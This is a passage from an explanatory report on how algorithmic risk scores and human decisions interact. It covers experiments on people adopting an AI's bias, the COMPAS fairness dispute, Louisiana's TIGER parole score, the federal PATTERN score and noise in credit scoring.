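An algorithm's advice can also produce unequal decisions because people apply it differently to different groups. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reported an early test with 554 online workers. Each worker estimated the chance that each of 25 criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss court if released before trial. About half of the workers also saw a risk score that the researchers had built from five facts about each defendant, not including race. The score was well calibrated and about as accurate as those used in American courts.

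Green and Chen measured the score's influence on estimates about each defendant as

I = (t − c)/(r − c)

where r is the score, c is the average estimate by workers who didn't see it and t is the average by those who did. If c is 30 per cent, r is 50 per cent and t is 42 per cent, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a relative difference of 26 per cent.

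The difference was small in absolute terms. Scores higher than the unaided estimate raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a gap that was not quite statistically significant. Analysing each prediction separately gave a similar gap that was statistically significant.

Workers also set the risk higher than the score more often for Black defendants (30 per cent of predictions) than for white defendants (22 per cent). Race itself did not significantly predict these departures from the score, but prior arrests and convictions did, and Black defendants had more of them on average. The score already accounted for prior arrests and convictions, so the workers were in effect counting them twice.

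The score still made people more accurate. The share of law-abiding defendants whom workers rated as likely to offend or miss court fell from 17.7 to 14.8 per cent, although it would have been 10.1 per cent using the score alone. The experiment tested only how the score affected workers' judgments. Their estimates did not affect who went free, and no later model was trained on them.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that officials deciding whether to release someone must balance risk against other goals, so better predictions need not produce better decisions. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a NeurIPS conference talk, reports that people in their experiments on pretrial release and lending became more averse to risk when they saw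 risk scores. If loan officers reacted the same way, they would approve fewer people, and the bank would have fewer repayment records to correct its model with.

### Errors that outlast the advice

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people return to their own judgment once a biased algorithm is switched off, which would limit its lasting damage. Participants looked at images made up of dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictitious disease from whichever colour was more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most images but was always wrong about those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones. People working without the AI rarely found these images difficult.

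In a first experiment with 169 students, those with the AI misdiagnosed an average of 2.2 of the ten misleading images, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two later online experiments added a second phase, in which the AI was taken away from some participants and given to others who hadn't had it.

| Errors on the misleading images | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 199 participants: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
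| 199 participants: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 197 participants: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 197 participants: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had used the AI kept making the same kind of mistake it made after they no longer had its help. They also tended to make that mistake on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never advised them on. Practising alone first did not protect people, since those who had made few errors alone made many once they had the AI's advice. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to protect them either, since 81 per cent of participants in the last experiment said they had noticed some.

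Vicente and Matute describe this as a long-term influence, but the second phase came in the same session as the first, so the experiments show only that the errors continue after the advice stops. The results make it more plausible that people could pass an old model's errors to a new one, because an organisation that collected fresh, unaided judgments from staff who had used the old model might still collect some of its errors.

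*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on whether warnings reduce how much of an AI's bias people acquire. In the first, with 175 students, those told how often the AI was wrong acquired less of its bias than those told how often it was right, although the two statements were equivalent. In the second, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In the third, with 243 people, those who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than those who worked without the AI.

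### The step back into a model

None of these experiments trained a new model on the decisions of people whom an earlier model had influenced. Glickman and Sharot trained a model on people's judgments and then tested how it influenced people. Wilson and colleagues and Green and Chen studied only how advice affected decisions, while Vicente and Matute also tested people after the advice ended. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, wrote that nobody could yet reliably predict how adaptive algorithms and people would affect each other, and the later experiments fill only part of that gap.

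A direct test would need at least two rounds of training. Researchers could train a model on recruiters' ratings, have new recruiters use it, and train a second model on the new recruiters' ratings. They could then compare the second model with one trained on the ratings of recruiters who had worked alone. They would need this comparison because a model can become more biased than the human labels it is trained on, even if no earlier model influenced those labels. In the face task, the figure rose from 53 per cent in the human labels to 65 per cent in the first network's.

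### Do professionals behave differently?

Most participants were students or online workers with little at stake. Green and Chen paid a bonus of up to $2 for accurate predictions, while Wilson and colleagues paid a flat $8.65. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues that such participants lack the training and professional norms that can lead judges to depart from a risk score, for example by showing leniency to young defendants.

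The short sessions could have understated the effects, because participants in the face task were still becoming more biased in the last block and might have continued to with longer use. The sessions could also have overstated the effects, because participants saw only the network's answers and not the correct ones. A loan officer eventually learns which approved borrowers defaulted and can adjust.

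Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues provide the strongest answer to the objection about online workers. They tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or a discriminatory one. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions. The results suggest that professional experience alone doesn't enable people to filter out discriminatory advice. But this was an experiment, so it doesn't show how the same people would act if they had to justify a decision to an applicant or a court.

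Vicente and Matute also cite two studies from medicine. In an experiment, biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts decided to respond to mental health emergencies, while people without the recommendations showed no bias. In a case study, clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The researchers believed the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

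Other hiring studies suggest that people sometimes correct an algorithm's bias. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier results on whether people increase or reduce this bias as inconsistent, citing *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) among others. They also cite an experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

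## Parole and court risk scores in use

American courts and prisons apply risk scores to defendants and prisoners. Their records show how much the scores differ between groups and what officials do with them, but rarely cover a system for long enough to show whether a bias grew.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. For *Machine Bias*, a non-profit newsroom's investigation, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then checked who faced new charges within two years.

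COMPAS scores were wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but in different ways. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk (the false positive rate). Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk (the false negative rate). Even after Angwin and colleagues allowed for age, sex, criminal history and later offending, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

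Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) that the scores were equally predictive for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk in ProPublica's data, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV.

Both descriptions of the data are correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed how they fit together. Take a group of N people and call its base rate p, so that pN of them will have a new arrest. If a tool misses a share FNR of those people, it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

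FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups, but the base rates are 50 and 40 per cent.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| New arrest within two years | 600 | 480 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 390 | 312 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 260 | 208 |
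| False positive rate | 260/600 = 43% | 208/720 = 29% |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be arrested later, but among people who are not arrested, those in the group with the higher base rate of arrest are far more likely to have been flagged. A court could lower that group's false positive rate to 29 per cent without making flags less reliable, but the tool would then miss 57 per cent of the group's future arrests instead of 35 per cent.

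*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores with many levels. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who will reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who won't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Better data or a better model would not remove the conflict unless it made prediction perfect.

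Unequal false positive rates show which group bears more of the mistakes, but they do not by themselves prove that a score misjudges anyone. A court has to decide how much that difference matters. The Broward data follow one set of people through one round of scoring, so they can show bias in that round but not whether it lasts or grows.

The proofs take the base rate as given, and in this dispute the base rate was a rate of new arrests. Suppose 60 per cent of each group commits another crime, but police arrest five in six offenders in one group and four in six in the other. The measured base rates are then 50 and 40 per cent, as in the table, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. Uneven patrols can create this difference in the chance of arrest, and the policing loop can preserve it. The newsroom and Northpointe both counted arrests or charges, so neither could detect it in its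 calculation.

### How Louisiana turned a score into a barrier

Louisiana's TIGER score began as a way to decide which prisoners needed help. The state corrections department and Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, which funds such projects, describes it as a tool for planning a prisoner's return to the community, which is meant to start when the prisoner enters prison. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to give the people at highest risk the most counselling, therapy and job training. Rhode Island similarly used the LSI–R questionnaire to help lower prisoners' risk.

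TIGER's developers used 15 years of data on what happened to more than 100,000 people after they left Louisiana's prisons, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). The university put TIGER's accuracy at 80 per cent or more, compared with 62 per cent for the 13-question tool it replaced, but didn't define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, the old tool was hardly better than predicting that nobody would return to prison. That prediction would have been right for 57 per cent of the people released in 2010, judging by the five-year return rates in the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Recidivism in Adult Corrections* (2026).

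TIGER also had a role in parole well before the current law. Nordyke used a low score to help win the 2016 release of Andrew Hundley, who had been serving a life sentence since he was 15. The parole board began consulting the scores in 2018. LSU presented the scores as a way out of prison. The old tool had rated most people as medium risk, so almost no one got out, according to Ed Shihadeh, TIGER's other creator. TIGER rated most as low risk.

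A low-risk rating had been in the parole statute even longer, as one of the conditions in the Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 195* (2010). Before 2024, a prisoner who met all the conditions could get parole with two votes on a panel of three, while other eligible prisoners needed all three. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) removed the majority-vote route and made the conditions compulsory.

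Louisiana has required a unanimous vote and a low-risk score for parole since 1 August 2024, according to the state legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024). The prisoner must also have gone three years without a major disciplinary offence, taken 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them, completed any applicable drug or alcohol treatment, and finished an education or job skills course. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses a risk score to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population from parole.

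About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high scores, though some would be ineligible for parole anyway. Another 2024 law abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August of that year. The score therefore mainly affects people already in prison for older crimes, and the number it can exclude will shrink as they leave.

### What the score counts

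TIGER's inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations. Most of these are fixed by the time someone enters prison, and none records what the person has done there to change. The law separately requires classes and good conduct, but neither can lower the score.

Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that work history favours people from places with more jobs, and that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates but police arrest more Black people for drug use. These are good reasons to expect a racial gap in scores, but Black people already made up nearly two thirds of the prison population, and the investigation reports no TIGER ratings or error rates by race. The size of any gap the score itself creates is therefore unknown.

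Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes when the law took effect. He had a clean disciplinary record, had signed up for drug treatment, and had taken trade and anger management courses. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials told him that a moderate TIGER score made him ineligible.

Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history. In 2012, a court had sentenced him to 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. At his hearing in 2021, the prison warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

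Allen's success doesn't prove that his score was wrong. If 40 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend, 60 do not, and the score can't show which 60. The board could use other evidence to try to identify them, but the law no longer allowed it to do so in Alexander's case.

Governor Jeff Landry said the 2024 changes would protect the public and be fair to victims, and he blamed violent crime on lenient sentences and failed rehabilitation programmes. Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the parole bill, argued that hopeless applications were delaying deserving ones. The parole board's figures offer little support for his argument, since the number of cases it heard had fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023.

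The law may also face a constitutional challenge. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that it appears to lengthen sentences retroactively, because a chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the Supreme Court asked whether a later parole rule created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. No court appears to have decided whether the TIGER requirement creates such a risk.

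The requirement remains in Louisiana's *RS 15:574.2*, which lawmakers amended twice in 2025. That year, *House Bill No. 208* created a separate parole route for people facing deportation. The conditions for this route include approval from the governor and the local district attorney, but not a risk score.

### How much of the fall in parole is due to the score?

Louisiana's board paroled 858 people in the two years before Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after, according to a 2026 analysis by ProPublica. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48 to 26 per cent.

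The score stops people from getting a hearing, so it can explain only the fall in hearings. If the board had still approved 48 per cent of cases, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. By this calculation, fewer hearings account for 515 of the 673 lost releases and the lower approval rate for the other 158. Calculating the effect of the lower approval rate first reduces the number due to fewer hearings to 278. The score is also only one of several reasons for the fall in hearings.

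The timing is also evidence against blaming the score alone for the fall in parole. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* lists 71 grants of parole in 2024, or about six a month, and 114 in 2025. ProPublica's earlier investigation reported that releases fell from 32 a month in 2023 to about six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. If the two sources count in the same way, parole had already fallen to about six a month before the score became compulsory, and it rose in the law's first full year.

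Landry's appointments may explain part of the early drop. He named five of the seven board members, and two of them voted for parole in about 21 per cent of cases. The chair, whom his predecessor had appointed, voted for it nearly twice as often. The 2024 law also required a unanimous vote and a longer clean disciplinary record, and it made many people convicted of violent or sexual crimes wait five years to reapply.

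The board also points to older causes. A 2017 reform made more people eligible for parole, and releases declined once many of them had left prison. The share of prisoners serving time for violent crimes rose from about 43 per cent in 2012 to more than 55 per cent in 2025, which left the board with harder cases.

The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score between 1 August and 13 December 2024, which is the most direct evidence of the score's effect. Those hearings would have led to about 18 releases at the later approval rate of 26 per cent, or about 34 at the earlier rate of 48 per cent. These figures leave out everyone whose score kept them from getting a hearing date.

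Forecasts of the law's wider impact don't isolate the score's effect either. In *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) cite a prediction by the research organisation Crime and Justice Institute that the prison population will double by 2034. The prediction covers the whole rollback of parole, including its abolition for new crimes.

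### The loops around TIGER

A parole decision can affect a person's chance of parole decades later. Alexander had violated an earlier parole, for a 1994 drug conviction, by drinking and staying out after curfew. Past parole violations weigh heavily in TIGER, so these contributed to the score that lost him his parole hearing.

The score may also make officers more likely to detect such violations. A corrections official told LSU that TIGER helps parole officers decide whom to spend time with and whom only to spot-check. Suppose two parolees each break curfew once a month, and an officer checks one of them every week and the other twice a year. The first is much more likely to have a violation on his record, and if he returns to prison, it will raise his next score.

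The official also warned that close supervision can make low-risk people more likely to return to prison by taking them away from work and family. If a score overstates someone's risk, the closer supervision that follows could therefore raise that person's actual risk. Nobody appears to have measured this feedback loop in Louisiana.

Technical violations might also distort the label that TIGER learned to predict. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections counts a return to custody as recidivism whether it is for breaking parole rules or for a new felony. If TIGER's developers used the same definition, the model partly predicts how strictly officers enforce the rules. Enforcement can change quickly, as when the parole board revoked parole at 195 hearings in 2025, up from 96 in 2024.

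People barred from hearings also cannot show that they would have succeeded on parole. This resembles the selective labels problem in lending, but the gap in Louisiana's data is narrower because many prisoners with moderate or high scores eventually leave under supervision, through time off that the law grants for good behaviour. Parole board decisions accounted for only 328 of the state's 9,950 releases in 2023. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole now reviews some good-behaviour releases to set suitable conditions.

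The corrections department can therefore still learn how people with moderate scores behave after prison, but not how they would have behaved if the board had released them earlier. Before 2024, board members disagreed about moderate scores. Some refused everyone with one, while Tony Marabella, a former judge, gave more weight to what a prisoner had accomplished. That disagreement produced outcomes such as Allen's, and the new rule largely ended this source of evidence.

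These outcomes reach the model only if it is retrained. In 2021 LSU described TIGER as continuously validated and fine-tuned, and its researchers were developing separate versions for men and women. No public record appears to show whether anyone has retrained it since, and the corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about its use of the tool. Without retraining, a revocation can still raise a person's score, but any error in the weight TIGER gives to revocations will persist rather than grow.

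### Why parolees return to prison less often

The parole board and critics of the 2024 law both cite the low return rate of parolees. ProPublica reported that 22.2 per cent of people released on parole returned to custody within five years, compared with 40.3 per cent of people released at the end of their sentences. The board's chair used similar figures as evidence that structured review and supervision work.

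The 40.3 per cent figure is described wrongly. In the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' tables, it covers everyone released in 2017, including parolees. Excluding the 288 people the board paroled raises it only to 40.7 per cent. The remaining group still includes people released early for good behaviour, so 40.7 per cent isn't the return rate after a full term.

Even with a correct comparison group, the difference in return rates would not measure the effect of parole, because the board tries to choose people who will succeed. Suppose half of all prisoners have a 20 per cent chance of returning to prison and the other half have a 60 per cent chance, whether or not they are paroled. If the board paroles a small number from the safer half, about 20 per cent of parolees will return, compared with about 40 per cent of everyone else.

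The gap has also varied widely. For people released in 2010, the five-year rate was 36.0 per cent for parolees and 43.0 per cent overall. For those released in 2018, it was 16.2 and 38.7 per cent. Changes in whom the board selected could explain much of this variation. Counting technical violations tends to narrow the gap by raising parolees' rate, since only people under supervision can return to prison for breaking its rules.

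Louisiana assigns board members to most panels at random, so researchers could get a more reliable estimate by comparing similar prisoners who faced lenient or strict panels. They could also estimate the effect of losing access to parole by comparing people just above and just below TIGER's low-risk cut-off.

### The federal PATTERN score

The federal prison system uses a score called PATTERN to help decide who can leave early. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes. Those with minimum or low scores can generally use the credits to move sooner to home confinement or supervised release, while those with higher scores find it harder to do so.

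Unlike TIGER, PATTERN counts some things that prisoners can change, such as recent misconduct and completed programmes, and staff reassess prisoners periodically. In 2020 the Justice Department removed age at first arrest or conviction from PATTERN after critics warned about racial disparities. TIGER still used age at first arrest when its score became a condition of parole.

The law also requires regular checks of PATTERN's accuracy. In its *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, the National Institute of Justice found that the score predicted reoffending well overall, but better for some racial groups than others. In several comparisons with white people, the general score overstated the risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people. The score for violent reoffending sometimes understated the risk for people of colour.

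These errors are a different problem from the one in dispute over COMPAS. A score that overstates one group's risk relative to another's is miscalibrated, whatever the groups' base rates. Recalibration can correct that, though it will not equalise the false positive rates. The revalidation can't establish whether decisions based on PATTERN caused the errors, since that would require tracing the effects of those decisions through later versions of the score.

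### Algorithms compared with judges

Even if a risk score is flawed, the people it replaces may not do better. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with New York City's bail judges, using about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm mainly predicted missed court dates, because New York law required judges to consider only flight risk.

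Judges released about half of the defendants the algorithm ranked as the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, using the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed court dates. Such gains were possible in the simulation while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

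To limit the selective labels problem, the researchers used a method they call contraction, which relies on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 126 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 96 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 that the algorithm ranks riskiest | 800 | 76 |

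The algorithm starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released and removes the 100 it considers riskiest. If 50 of those 100 missed court, 76 missed court dates remain among 800 releases, compared with 96 for the strict judge. Every outcome in this comparison is on record, because the lenient judge released all 900 people.

Contraction can test only an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did, and it provides no outcomes for defendants whom both judges would jail. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore filled in missing outcomes for their headline estimates using released defendants who looked similar in the data. They also tested how the results would change if jailed defendants were riskier than they looked. The contraction results are stronger evidence because they need fewer assumptions about jailed defendants.

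The method also depends on disagreement between judges. If a court replaced its judges with one algorithm and one cut-off, researchers could no longer use lenient judges to check the algorithm's errors. The New York data came from human decisions, so the study can't show how the algorithm would perform after several rounds of learning from its own decisions.

In most courts, judges see a score but can ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing, which was partly meant to keep low-risk people convicted of non-violent crimes out of prison. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

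Age was part of the explanation. Young defendants had high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often treated youth as a reason for mercy. This leniency would look like a mistake if measured only against an algorithm's predictions of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac therefore argue that earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges misjudge risk, since judges had a different aim in some of the decisions that looked like errors.

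## Lending algorithms in use

Credit histories can affect people for decades, as a parole violation can affect a prisoner's risk score. Credit bureaus compile reports on people's loans and payments, and scoring companies use the reports to predict default. These predictions depend on past access to credit, because someone who would have repaid a loan but never got one lacks the evidence of being a good risk that someone who has repaid several loans has.

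### Thin files and noisy scores

Lenders call a credit report thin if it covers few accounts or only a short history. A thin report gives a model little data, so the score contains more random error, which can make an applicant look like a better or worse risk than she is. If a lender refuses her, or she turns down a loan because the rate is high, her file gains no record of repayment and stays thin.

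When the imaginary lender stopped lending to group B, only that lender lost evidence about how the group repays. In practice, every lender that consults the credit bureau sees the same thin file, so a refusal by one bank can contribute to a refusal by another. Sharing files can also help break the loop, because a loan from any lender that reports to the bureau gives the others more evidence.

About one US adult in eight had no usable credit score in December 2020, the date of the latest official estimates. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), written for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, estimates that 7.0 million adults, or 2.7 per cent, had no credit record. Another 9.8 per cent, about 25 million people, had a record that was too old or too sparse for a commercial model to score.

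The bureau's widely cited earlier report estimated that 25.9 million adults had no record in 2010. Kambara and Luce lowered that figure to 13.5 million, mainly because the original data left out records containing only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. With this correction, the share of adults with a score rose from 81.6 per cent in 2010 to 87.5 per cent in 2020. This is evidence against a trap that catches a growing share of the population, but Kambara and Luce have not yet broken the change down by group.

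People who do have a score can still lose out because of noise. Suppose that applicants with thick and thin files are equally creditworthy, and that a perfect score would average 680 in both groups, with a bell-shaped spread and a variance v of 3,600. Actual scores add random error with variance n. A lender's best estimate for someone with an actual score of s is

estimate = 680 + w(s − 680), where w = v/(v + n)

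If n is 900 for thick files, then w is 0.8 and an applicant with a score of 740 gets an estimate of 728. If n is 3,600 for thin files, then w is 0.5 and the same score gives an estimate of 710. A lender with a cut-off of 720 approves the first applicant and refuses the second. Overall, it approves 23 per cent of people with thick files and 17 per cent of those with thin files, although 25 per cent of each group deserve a score above 720.

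Noise can raise approvals as well as reduce them. With a cut-off of 640, the lender would approve 77 per cent of people with thick files and 83 per cent of people with thin ones, because it would assume that applicants it knew little about were close to the average. Noise does the most harm to groups in which lenders refuse most applicants.

### How much of the mortgage gap is noise?

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, predicted default by mortgage applicants. They compared its accuracy between minority and other applicants, and between the lowest-income quarter and the rest. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and the credit bureau estimated incomes.

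To deal with selective labels, the researchers looked at how refused applicants handled other debts. About 91 per cent of these applicants had a loan or credit card in the next two years, so the researchers could check whether they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. This is an imperfect proxy for mortgage default, because only 42 per cent of approved applicants who fell that far behind on another debt also fell behind on their mortgage.

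Blattner and Nelson measured a credit score's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was 86.3 per cent for non-minority applicants and 80.5 per cent for minority applicants, and 86.8 per cent for higher-income applicants and 78.7 per cent for low-income ones.

This measure helps distinguish noise from bias in the score. If everyone in a group had a score 40 points too low, their ranking would stay the same, and so would the score's measured accuracy within the group. Noise changes the ranking and weakens the relationship between score and default, which was weaker for minority and low-income applicants. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, when groups differed in underlying risk, noise alone could make people with the same score default at different rates in different groups. Researchers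 often interpret that pattern as bias.

A better model might reduce the noise. US law bars lenders from using race in credit models, so a single formula could fit the majority well and everyone else badly. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables. They then tried a separate model for each group and a shared model that gave the groups equal weight.

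| Accuracy in the test sample | Non-minority | Minority | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 82.9% | 77.4% | 5.5 |
| New machine-learning model | 88.7% | 84.0% | 4.7 |
| Separate model for each group | 88.7% | 83.9% | 4.8 |
| Shared model with equal weights | 88.6% | 84.0% | 4.6 |

The new model was more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for everyone else. But using separate models and equal weights hardly changed the accuracy gap between the groups, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the data.

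Differences in credit files explain about half of the gap. VantageScore's accuracy was 72 per cent for people with one or two accounts and 85 per cent for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Together, the thickness of the file, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage explained 46 per cent of the gap by race and 53 per cent of the gap by income.

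The remaining gap was largest among people who had never defaulted. One possible reason is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, so their credit reports are less useful for predicting default. Borrowing from payday lenders, which often don't report to the main bureaus, did not seem to explain the gap, because adding payday loan records to the models didn't reduce it.

Blattner and Nelson needed the default rate among borrowers whom banks only just approve to work out how noise affects approvals. To estimate it, they used the rise in lending in poorer neighbourhoods shortly before regulators examine banks' records under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages such lending. If a bank makes 10 extra loans before an examination and 3 extra borrowers default, the default rate among these marginal borrowers is 30 per cent. The actual rate was 6.9 per cent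 for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others. These similar rates give no sign that banks held minority applicants to a higher standard.

The researchers fitted a model of mortgage lending to these and other figures. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. They then calculated what would happen if scores were equally precise for both groups but applicants' actual risks stayed the same.

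| Approval rates | Disadvantaged group | Other applicants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority status, current scores | 37.4% | 54.5% | 17.1 |
| Minority status, equally precise scores | 45.4% | 54.5% | 9.1 |
| Low income, current scores | 35.7% | 53.5% | 17.8 |
| Low income, equally precise scores | 36.5% | 53.5% | 17.0 |

Noise explains nearly half of the approval gap for minority applicants but very little of the gap for low-income applicants, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of about half for disadvantaged groups in general. More precise scores would help lenders find creditworthy low-income applicants, but would also reveal bad risks they now approve. The low-income estimates are also less reliable, because examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group. All these figures come from a model that leaves out interest rates and assumes perfect competition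 between lenders.

Mistaken refusals would be more common if lenders relied on credit scores alone. When Blattner and Nelson removed all other information from their model, the rate of mistaken refusals rose from 9.7 to 14.0 per cent for minority applicants and from 6.2 to 12.6 per cent for low-income applicants.

### Why a fairness rule can't fill in a file

A fairness rule can change how many people with thin credit files get loans, but it can't help the lender identify which of them would repay. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper and 60 of them would repay. Creditworthy people in another group have an 80 per cent chance of approval. Equal opportunity requires the same chance for the 60 creditworthy applicants, so the lender must approve 80 of the 100 at random. About 48 of those borrowers will repay and 32 will default. The defaults cost the lender money and damage the borrowers'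 credit scores, the kind of delayed harm that Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled.

Now suppose that rent records let the lender pick out 60 applicants, of whom 48 would repay. It could then approve the same number of creditworthy people with only 12 defaults. The fairness rule would still weaken the thin-file loop, since all 80 borrowers would add to their credit files, but it would lead to 20 more defaults than using rent records. Blattner and Nelson argue that better scoring methods may not be enough, and that disadvantaged groups may need more opportunities to build a credit record.

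### Who gains from machine learning

Several studies examine which borrowers would benefit if lenders replaced older scoring methods with machine learning. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Machine Learning on Credit Markets*, predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine-learning models. In a simple model of the credit market, machine learning also increased disparities in interest rates.

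A more accurate model can have this effect without changing any group's average predicted risk. Suppose an old model predicts a 10 per cent chance of default for everyone in two groups of 100. A new model predicts 5 per cent for 60 people in the first group and 17.5 per cent for the other 40. In the second group, it predicts 4 per cent for 40 people and 14 per cent for the other 60. The average is still 10 per cent in both groups, but predicted risk falls for 60 people in the first and only 40 in the second.

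Fuster and colleagues consider two possible explanations for unequal gains. Even when race is deleted from the data, a flexible model may find real patterns of risk that a simpler formula misses, or it may infer race by combining variables that the law allows.

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) reached a result more favourable to machine learning. They compared a widely used credit score with their own model of consumer default and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model worked better with poor-quality data, which made it more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers and improved these groups' standing.

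The two findings can both be true because the studies use different baselines. Albanesi and Vamossy compare machine learning with a commercial score, which may leave more room for improvement than the traditional mortgage models that Fuster and colleagues used. Blattner and Nelson's new model also improved on a commercial score, by 6.6 points for minority applicants and 5.8 points for others. But better accuracy doesn't guarantee more approvals, since some applicants turn out to be worse risks than they seemed. All three studies compare predictions on existing data, so they can't show how a model would perform after retraining on the loans it had approved.

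### Algorithms and loan officers

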